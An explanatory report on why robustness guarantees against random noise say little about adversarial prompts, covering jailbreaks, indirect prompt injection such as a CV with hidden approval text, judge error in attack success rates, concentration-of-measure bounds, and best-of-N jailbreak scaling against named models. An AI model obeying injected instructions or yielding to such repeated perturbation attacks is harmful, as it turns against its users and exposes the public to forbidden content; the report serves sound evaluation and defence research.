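# Why robustness guarantees against random perturbation fail against adversarial prompts

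## What a robustness guarantee for a language model claims

A robustness guarantee for a language model is a statement that the model will keep behaving as its developer intends when its input changes. Guarantees may be based on tests or mathematical proof, and they cover different kinds of changes. Many cover random perturbations, which are changes drawn from a fixed probability distribution, such as replacing one character in ten, regardless of their effect on the model. Attackers instead try an input, observe the model's response, and adjust the input to make failure more likely. An input found this way is called an optimised attack.

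A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program builds an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The prompt is all the text the model starts from: the application developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and any web page, email or file that the application pastes in. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help in making a weapon. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other answer. Training makes a refusal likely after certain prompts, but doesn't establish how likely one is after a prompt that nobody thought of during training.

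### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a publisher's reading assistant might refuse to tell a reader who the murderer is in a crime novel, but then write a letter in which the murderer confesses to a friend, signed with the murderer's real name, when the same reader asks for one. The reader is the attacker, and the attack harms the publisher. If the forbidden answer concerns a weapon, it may harm the public too.

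A prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads to turn the model against its user's intent. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve that candidate for interview. The candidate harms the recruiter without ever accessing the recruiter's system. David C attributes the weakness to the fact that the model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in line between instructions and data. He therefore treats prompt injection as a risk to reduce and doubts that anyone will ever remove it completely.

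People often confuse the two terms, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained in the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds to the confusion by also using "direct" prompt injection for attacks that the user carries out. Its "indirect" prompt injection is the CV case, in which a third party attacks and the user is often the one harmed. This report uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

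The difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters for guarantees because the attackers control different parts of the prompt. A jailbreaker writes the whole user message. An attacker who injects a prompt writes only one passage of it and may have to guess what the rest contains. A guarantee that covers changes to a pasted document may therefore offer no protection against a user who rewrites the request.

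### Four questions and three formulas

If a vendor claims that a model resists 99% of attacks, nobody can use that claim until the vendor specifies which inputs it covers, who chooses the input, who makes the random draws, and what probability of failure remains.

Published figures differ widely on these points. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, puts the chance that one attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The inputs are jailbreaks taken from public competitions, some in a single message and some spread over a conversation. The randomness presumably lies in which attack comes up and in how the model responds. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) computes a percentage for a defence that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of each prompt.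 It holds the attacker's prompt fixed, and all the randomness comes from the defender's alterations. Both figures are probabilities that an attack succeeds or fails, but neither can be converted into the other.

Let x be a prompt, r a change to it, and F(x, r) the probability that the model fails on the changed prompt, either by giving the forbidden answer or by obeying the injected instruction. Eₓ is the average over prompts drawn from a stated distribution, and Eᵣ is the average over random changes. Similarly, maxₓ and maxᵣ are the highest values over a stated set of prompts and a stated set of changes. The small number ε is the failure probability that the guarantee allows.

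Average-case guarantee: Eₓ Eᵣ F(x, r) ≤ ε

Smoothed guarantee: maxₓ Eᵣ F(x, r) ≤ ε

Worst-case guarantee: maxₓ maxᵣ F(x, r) ≤ ε

Under the average-case guarantee, the model fails with probability at most ε when a prompt is drawn at random and then changed at random. Under the smoothed guarantee, the same bound holds when an adversary picks any prompt in the set and the change is random. Under the worst-case guarantee, the adversary picks both the prompt and the change, and ε is normally zero, so the guarantee is that no input in the set causes failure.

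In the smoothed guarantee, the maximum is outside the average, so the adversary has to choose a prompt before the noise is drawn. If the adversary could see the noise before choosing, a different and weaker guarantee would apply.

An average cannot exceed the maximum of the same values, so if the random draws stay inside the stated sets, a worst-case guarantee implies the smoothed one, and the smoothed one implies the average-case one. The reverse implications do not hold, and the failure rates can differ greatly. Suppose 10,000 prompts are arranged in a circle and exactly one makes the model fail. A random change moves a prompt by up to five places in either direction or leaves it where it is, with all eleven outcomes equally likely. If the starting prompt is also drawn at random, the model fails once in 10,000 draws on average, so the average-case failure rate is 0.01%. An adversary who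 knows where the bad prompt is can start from it or from a prompt within five places of it, and the random change then lands on the bad prompt one time in eleven, for a smoothed failure rate of about 9%. An adversary who also controls the change succeeds every time, so the worst-case failure rate is 100%.

None of the three formulas measures usefulness, so a model that refused every request would satisfy all of them against jailbreaks with ε equal to zero. Robey and colleagues therefore require any defence to preserve the model's ability to answer ordinary prompts. The testing company Artificial Analysis likewise measures both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in its Safety Index, launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

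### Attack success rates and the judge

Since ε is usually unknown, researchers estimate it, and their usual yardstick is the attack success rate: the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. Robey and colleagues write it as a plain average. For n attack prompts,

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n,

where J is 1 for each prompt whose answer counts as a jailbreak and 0 for each of the others. This is the average-case quantity again, with a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution.

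That makes it an estimate of a probability, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this probability has no definite value until somebody fixes a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions under which the attacker works, and a criterion of success. The paper illustrates the problem with a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a model from 2023, which had reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate came from sampling 392 answers per harmful request and scoring the most promising one, while the second came from a single answer per request. The two percentages therefore measure different things and don't show which attack is better.

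A further difficulty sits in J. Somebody or something has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and this judge may be a person, a search for telltale phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Judges make mistakes in both directions. If a is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a tester should expect to observe is

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × a + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − a).

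If a model's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is 0.9% plus 4.95%, or nearly 6%, most of which comes from false alarms. The better a model resists attack, the more its measured failure rate depends on the judge's false alarms.

Real judges can do worse than that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that four open-weight models gave under attack. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance. The labelled answers were hard cases, since another automated judge had flagged them all as harmful, so the result does not apply to answers in general. The human labellers found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, a little over a fifth. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest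 rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Panels of judges are a common remedy. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) counts a jailbreak only if four of five judge models from different companies agree. On the same 6,840 suspected jailbreaks, the most lenient judge called 20% harmful and the strictest called 66.5% harmful, so the choice of a single judge could have changed the study's results by a factor of three. Judges that agree may still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, for some kinds of request, its judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labellers.

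### What the attacker knows, and whether the attack adapts

An attack success rate also depends on what the tester lets the attacker see. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its parameters and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between black-box attackers who see the model's scores for every possible token and those who see only the finished text. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for the range between white-box and black-box access, for example when an attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Someone typing into a commercial chatbot usually has text-only access, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. White-box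 attacks make strong assumptions, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that they are worth studying mainly because they test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

A static test of a defence uses a fixed set of attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks to beat it. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive tests support a claim of robustness. Their adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke all twelve published defences they tested. They give the attacker a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power is needed to break it.

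Franco recently measured how much feedback helps an attacker, even with text-only access and without an attack tailored to a particular defence. On Anthropic's Opus 4.8, fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks in 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. A search in which an attacking model kept rewriting its prompts based on the target's answers succeeded on 667 of 7,826 harmful requests, or 8.5%. These rates somewhat overstate the search's advantage, because each search tries many prompts while each fixed disguise is a single try. But each harmful request went through six disguises, so even if all 80 successes fell on different requests, the disguises succeeded on only about 1% of requests. On the newer Fable 5, the rates were 0.04% for the disguises and 5.0% for the search.

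Developers also run into the limits of fixed tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so OpenAI trained a separate model to generate attacks.

A test finds only the failures that its attack finds, however strong the attack is. It therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum in the worst-case formula, whereas a guarantee has to give an upper bound. The formula doesn't depend on the attacker's access to the model, because the maximum is taken over every input in the set, including inputs that no real attacker would have the knowledge or luck to find.

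Random perturbations are easy to sample, and averages over them obey well-understood theorems, so a researcher can prove upper bounds on those averages without knowing how the model works inside. But the noise comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the model's responses, whereas an attacker can use those responses to choose the next change. Under what conditions can a defender use a guarantee about random changes to conclude anything about changes an attacker chooses?

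## Why failures can lie close to inputs that survive random noise

Random and chosen changes to an input are easiest to compare in an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes. The program receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. A change to the image is another list of d numbers, with a direction and a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The classifier divides the space into regions, one per class, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. An image changes class when a change moves it across a boundary, and the length needed depends on the direction.

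### The square root of d

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much further an image must travel in a random direction than in the worst one. The calculation is simplest for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes

f(x) = w·x + b

and picks the class by the sign of the result. Here w is a fixed list of d weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The boundary, where f = 0, is flat. If an image x₀ moves a distance t in a direction v, where v has length 1, the output becomes f(x₀) + t(w·v). It changes fastest when v lies along w, and the image then reaches the boundary after a distance

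r* = |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Along any other line through x₀ the distance is r* / |cos θ|, with θ the angle between v and w.

Now let v be random. If we rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one, cos θ is the first entry of v. The squares of the d entries of v add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each is 1/d on average. A typical value of |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, and the typical distance to the boundary is about √d × r*.

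For a 32-by-32 image, √d is about 55. The factor varies considerably between random directions, and for one in twenty it is about half that or less. But nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to w, so random noise ten times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary would push this image across it less than once in ten million tries.

### Noise that is only slightly adversarial

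An attacker may control only part of the change. Fawzi and colleagues model this as semi-random noise, where m directions are chosen at random and the attacker picks the most damaging combination of them. The most damaging combination points along the part of w that lies within those m directions. By the same averaging as before, the squared length of that part is about m/d of the squared length of w, so the distance to the boundary is about √(d/m) × r*.

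The perturbation is random noise when the attacker controls one dimension (m = 1) and the worst case when the attacker controls all of them (m = d). An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times the minimum, however large d is. For the larger photographs in the paper's experiments, a random direction needs about 400 times the minimum, so controlling 1% of the dimensions removes most of the protection that randomness seemed to give. In the setting the paper plots, the formula is accurate to within about 15% once the attacker controls 250 dimensions.

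Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the argument holds only if they curve gently. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature at each point on the boundary by fitting the largest possible ball that touches it there and stays inside one region. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary, R, describes its sharpest bend. Over a sideways distance t, a surface with radius R departs from flatness by about t²/2R. An image moving in a random direction travels about √d × r* to reach the boundary, so the departure is about d × r*²/2R. This must be small compared with r*, so R must be much larger than d × r*. For semi-random noise, R need only be much larger than (d/m) × r*, which is 100 × r* when the attacker controls 1% of the dimensions. The theorem's exact condition, when m is large, is that R must be at least about five times (d/m) × r*. This condition applies to the boundary between each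 pair of nearby classes, so sharp corners where several classes meet don't violate it.

The researchers tested the formula on four networks, all from 2016 or earlier, with 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones, even when the attacker was limited to 1% of the dimensions. The curvature premise has weaker support, because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The researchers instead drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly flat close to the images.

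### What an error rate in noise implies

A developer usually knows how often a model fails under noise but not how far away the nearest failure is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, infer the distance from the failure rate. Suppose every number in the image receives independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points towards it matters, and that part is also normal with standard deviation σ. When the boundary is a distance D away, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for D gives

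D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The length of the noise is about σ√d, which is 5.54 for 3,072 dimensions. So a model that gets 99% of these noisy images right has an error more than 20 times closer to the clean image than the noisy images are. In three dimensions the noise would have a length of only about 0.17 and the gap would not exist, because the dimension affects the length of the noise but not D.

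As failures become rarer, their distance from the input grows very slowly. The formula gives a distance of 0.48 at an error rate of one in a million and 0.60 at one in a billion, which is only about a ninth of the length of the noise.

What if the boundary isn't flat? The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, gives a partial answer that needs no assumption about the model. Take any set of errors that noise hits with probability μ, where μ is below one half. Then the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), and it equals that value when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Flat boundaries are thus the best case: no other shape with the same error rate keeps noisy images further from trouble. (The same expression turns up in the radius that randomised smoothing certifies.)

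However, the inequality applies to noisy images, and an attacker usually starts from a clean one. Suppose a classifier is wrong about every image more than 5.7 away from the clean image and right about all the others. With σ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy images. Typical noisy images lie within about 0.2 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.7 away from the nearest error. The mathematics allows such a classifier, so whether clean images have errors nearby has to be tested by experiment.

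Ford and colleagues tested several classifiers on small and large photographs. For each image, they found the noise level that caused misclassification 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error by following the model's gradients. Most of the distances were close to what a flat boundary predicts. For one picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The noise had a length of about 31. The model that departed most from the prediction had been trained on images altered to fool it, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

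For noisy starting images, all five models in the comparison were already close to the isoperimetric limit. Such a model can keep its noisy images much further from errors only by making fewer errors in noise, which is hard. A network trained on noisy images classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones under the same noise. One handwritten-digit classifier was an exception to the general pattern, because it had become more robust to small chosen changes without improving in noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this classifier violates the assumption of a flat boundary.

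### From pixels to tokens

Words can't be changed by small numeric amounts, so a natural distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ, called the Hamming distance. For this distance, a different theorem replaces the isoperimetric inequality. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) studies spaces with "concentration of measure", meaning that most points lie close to any set that is not too small. Strings of independently drawn tokens form such a space, so if a model fails on some share of those strings, most other strings must be near a failure.

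The proof takes a few lines. Draw a string of n tokens, each independently of the others, and let h be the smallest number of token changes that turns it into a string on which the model fails. Changing one token can change h by at most 1. For any such function, McDiarmid's inequality states that

Pr[h ≤ a − c] ≤ exp(−2c²/n),

where a is the average of h and c is any positive number. Suppose a share ε of the strings fail. Those are exactly the strings with h = 0, so setting c = a gives ε ≤ exp(−2a²/n), which rearranges to

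a ≤ √(n ln(1/ε) / 2).

Mahloujifar and colleagues use this bound for an attacker who alters training examples, but it holds for any list of independent items. With n = 200 and one failure in 1,000 strings, the average distance to a failure is at most 26.3 tokens. By McDiarmid's inequality, h exceeds its average by √(n ln 2 / 2), or 8.3, for at most half the strings. So at least half of all 200-token strings lie within about 35 token changes of a failure.

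A random perturbation of the same size redraws the tokens at 35 randomly chosen positions from the original distribution. The result is another random string, so on average it fails one time in 1,000. For at least half of the strings, though, the right 35 changes cause failure with certainty.

As with images, making failures rarer helps little. Lowering the failure rate to one in a million raises the bound only from about 35 changes to about 46. The bound is a smaller fraction of a longer text because it grows only with the square root of the length. For 2,000 tokens and one failure in 1,000, it is about 109 changes, or 5% of the text instead of 17%.

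The bound assumes independent tokens, so it does not carry over to real prompts, whose tokens depend on one another. Independent draws produce gibberish, and the failure rate on gibberish may differ from the rate on sentences. Dependence between tokens can also make the conclusion false. Suppose 999 in 1,000 prompts are one word repeated 200 times, the rest are a different word repeated 200 times, and the model fails only on the second kind. The failure rate is one in 1,000, but every prompt of the first kind is 200 changes away from a failure.

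Image data raise the same doubt. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to a series of resolutions and found that each class of image occupies an exponentially smaller share of the space as the dimension grows. This breaks the assumptions of most concentration theorems and makes at least one well-known bound uninformative. It also satisfies a condition known to be necessary, but not sufficient, for a robust classifier to exist. But attacks still became easier as the resolution rose, in every type of network tested. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks, so the theorems' conclusions may well hold for reasons other than those in their proofs.

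Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives lower bounds on the error rate under attack that apply even to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs. Suppose inputs from two classes are paired so that the attacker can turn the first input of each pair into the second. Whatever label the classifier gives the second input, it is wrong about one of the two. If such pairs cover a share s of all inputs, the error rate under attack is at least s/2. This bound depends on how close together the classes lie, and training cannot lower it.

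### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoid the assumption of independent tokens by reasoning about the text that a model itself would produce. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, and write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

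P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before any prompt. It is as if a writer tossed a heavily biased coin once and then wrote the whole text in one of two characters. Text already on the page is evidence about which character is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s the odds in favour of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

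An attacker therefore wants a prompt that the bad character might well have written and the good one almost certainly would not have. Wolf and colleagues assume that the components are distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the second ratio by more than β on average. They also assume that the average score of the bad component's next sentence is at most some negative number γ. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

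(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the average score of the whole model's next sentence is below γ + ε.

For two behaviours in Meta's Llama models, the paper suggests that ln(1/α) may be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in 66 million dominates after five sentences, and one with a weight of one in ten trillion after seven. Standing instructions from the developer lengthen the required prompt in proportion to their own length. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best, the prompt needs only ln(n)/β more sentences.

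The theorem requires more than a finite probability of the behaviour, although the paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has one. If a model produces an insult as one sentence in a million, whatever text comes before, insults have nonzero probability but no prompt makes them more likely. This model has no component that fits the premises, because P₋ must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt and distinguishable from P₊ at every length. Any distribution can be split into a worse part and a better part, so the mixture itself assumes almost nothing, and the argument depends mainly on the bad part persisting. Training data contain abusive sources, which makes such a part plausible, but an abusive source may continue a courteous passage courteously.

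Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts. The original model's output converged on the copy's after about three sentences, close to the number their fitted values implied. This is good evidence that accumulated text can shift a model of that generation towards a persona, but weaker evidence about requests for weapons, because developers train models much harder against those than against disagreeableness. Franco's 2026 searches found jailbreaks of newer models, but did so by rewriting requests in response to the model's answers, which does not test this mechanism.

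*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) gives a second proof that jailbreaks exist after safety training. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as the thing to be made, and the query wrapped around it, and lets the attacker change only the query. The proof assumes that the model can still output harmful answers after training. Both proofs therefore apply only to training that suppresses a behaviour without removing it.

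### Whether anyone can find the failure

A failure may exist without anyone being able to find it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that a system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many, because adding irrelevant text to a working prompt produces a longer one that also works. An attacker can use this method only after finding a first working prompt.

The token bound has the same weakness. If one string in 1,000 fails, an attacker who doesn't mind which string fails can draw random strings until one does, but this is hopeless if only one in 10¹⁵ fails. At the lower rate, the bound still puts half of all 200-token strings within about 67 token changes of a failure, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to make 67 changes.

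*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attack can find a nearby failure in time polynomial in the input's length n if the parts of the input are independent and failures are not too rare, meaning that their rate is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n. The parts of real prompts are not independent, so we don't yet know how well a search will work on them or how much feedback it needs.

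Computational difficulty also gives a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only a failure that is near enough, not the nearest one. Ford and colleagues point out that computing the exact distance from an image to its nearest error is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their own gradient search still found errors at about the predicted distance for most images.

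## Safety estimates from average cases and what repeated attempts do to them

The simplest way to look for a failure is to try random inputs and see what the model does. A developer does this before release, and an attacker can do it afterwards. How much the developer's results limit the attacker's chances depends on how many inputs each of them tries.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a fixed distribution and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, a clean result like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which that probability is below 5%, which leaves

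p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 1,000 the limit is 0.3%. The model may be much safer than that, but 1,000 tests are too few to show it.

An attacker who makes N independent attempts, each with probability p of success, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.3% and N = 1,000, this comes to 95%, which is the chance that 1,000 random prompts include at least one failure, whether the tester or the attacker draws them. To be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of finding a failure, the tester needs about 300,000 clean tests. At any scale, the tester needs about 300 times as many draws as the attacker.

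The tests must also be independent. If each request either always fails or never does, sending 100 requests ten times each gives no more information than sending them once, so the limit is 3% rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 different requests would give.

Testing each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers. Testers often make a model pick its most likely next token every time so that others can reproduce the result. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 5% of the time in ordinary use will usually pass such a test, but 20 ordinary attempts with it have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) finds that models with more safety training fail fewer of these single-answer tests, but that most of their remaining risk lies in prompts that pass.

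### When some requests are harder than others

At Gray Swan's figure of 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards, the formula gives a 51% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. That is the right calculation for an attacker who draws a fresh attack from the same collection each time and is happy with any success. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request faces that request's own failure rate, θ. If E is the average over requests, the share of requests that N attempts will break is

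1 − E[(1 − θ)^N].

Suppose the average failure rate is 1%. If every request has that same rate, 100 independent attempts at each request break about 63% of them. If one request in 100 always fails and the others never do, any number of attempts breaks only 1%. The share of requests broken after N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N, where θ is the failure rate of each request. Using the average rate for every request gives the highest possible estimate, because (1 − θ)^N is a convex function of θ, so variation between requests raises its average and lowers the share broken.

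*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) works out an intermediate case. It assumes that the failure rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. A small α means that many requests have failure rates close to zero. With an average rate of 1%, 1,000 attempts break 91% of requests if α is 1, but only 37% if α is 0.1. A test that reports only the average rate cannot tell these two models apart.

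### One attempt and many in developers' figures

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Assuming independence therefore gives a fairly close estimate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate for a hundred, as one would expect if some targets are much harder than others.

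An attack's success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (the developer's published account of its tests) for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts.

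Opus 5, from July 2026, does much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If we treat the scenarios as independent draws, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%. On a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

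If each scenario has its own fixed failure rate, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed against Opus 5 in between 2.0% and 12.6% of scenarios. The lower figure applies if 2% of scenarios always fail and the others never do, and the upper one if every scenario is equally vulnerable. The range assumes that the 100th attempt is drawn in the same way as the first, so an attacker who learns from earlier attempts may exceed 12.6%.

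### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how well random perturbation works when an attacker can repeat it thousands of times. They randomly altered 159 harmful requests while keeping them readable, and sent each model up to 10,000 altered copies of each request, stopping at the first harmful answer. The attack uses the model's answers only to decide when to stop. An automated judge flagged harmful answers, which people then checked.

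When the researchers sent each request once and unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With 100 altered copies of each request, Sonnet's rate rose to 41%. With 10,000 copies, the rate was 78% for Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers.

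Hughes and colleagues fitted these results with the curve

−ln(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b).

The two rates for Sonnet correspond to a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. When the success rate is near 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the curve has the same form as the Beta result. The requests differ in difficulty. If they all had the same failure rate per attempt, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply more than 99% after 1,000, but 22% of requests were still unbroken after 10,000. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although the predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

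The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it isn't a power law, because the exponent drifts as N grows. In Biroli's model, the logarithms of the requests' failure rates approximately follow a bell curve. This leaves fewer requests with extremely low failure rates than a Beta distribution does, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N. That would also explain why forecasts based on a fixed exponent were too low. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 perturbations per request and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. The evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of it comes from adding noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do, but the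 same structure appeared when the noise altered characters instead.

Other researchers had reported that the curve becomes exponential when the number of attempts is large. Biroli attributes this to the finite list of requests, because every list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the unbroken share falls exponentially. The competing curves differ most in how many requests they predict will have failure rates too low for a test to measure, so a good fit up to 10,000 attempts is weak evidence that a curve will hold at a million.

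All of these calculations count attempts, but some attempts raise the chance of a successful attack more than others. In the Best-of-N experiments on text, trying 500 altered copies of each request succeeded for 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the unaltered request 500 times, depending on the model. Each altered copy has its own chance of breaking the model, and repeating one copy M times can't on average give a better chance than trying M different copies once each. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 draws in its own test were one attempt replicated, because neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varied.

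Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had worked and sent them again at temperature 1, where a model samples tokens with the probabilities it has computed. The prompts worked again only about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Sonnet. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak once will therefore often see a refusal. At temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, most prompts either kept working or kept failing. The whole attack was still nearly as effective for some models at that setting, with its success rate on text falling by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points. Much of the useful randomness must therefore have come from the altered prompts.

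### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3/n limit applies when a tester records only whether the model failed on each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same number of prompts by measuring how likely each one is to produce a failure, which they call the elicitation probability, p. A prompt with p = 0.001 will almost certainly pass a single test, but measuring p shows that the model sometimes fails on it. The highest values of p in a small test also suggest how high p will go in a larger one.

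The extrapolation relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Jones and colleagues first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three forms. They assume the one named after Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line in ψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to find the score that only one query in 100,000, say, would exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

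They tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude models from 2024. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with full sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

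A factor of ten makes a large difference when an attacker can keep trying. If the worst query has a failure probability of 0.01%, an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the probability is 0.1%, that chance is 63%. The forecasts are more useful for judging whether any failure is likely among a very large number of ordinary queries.

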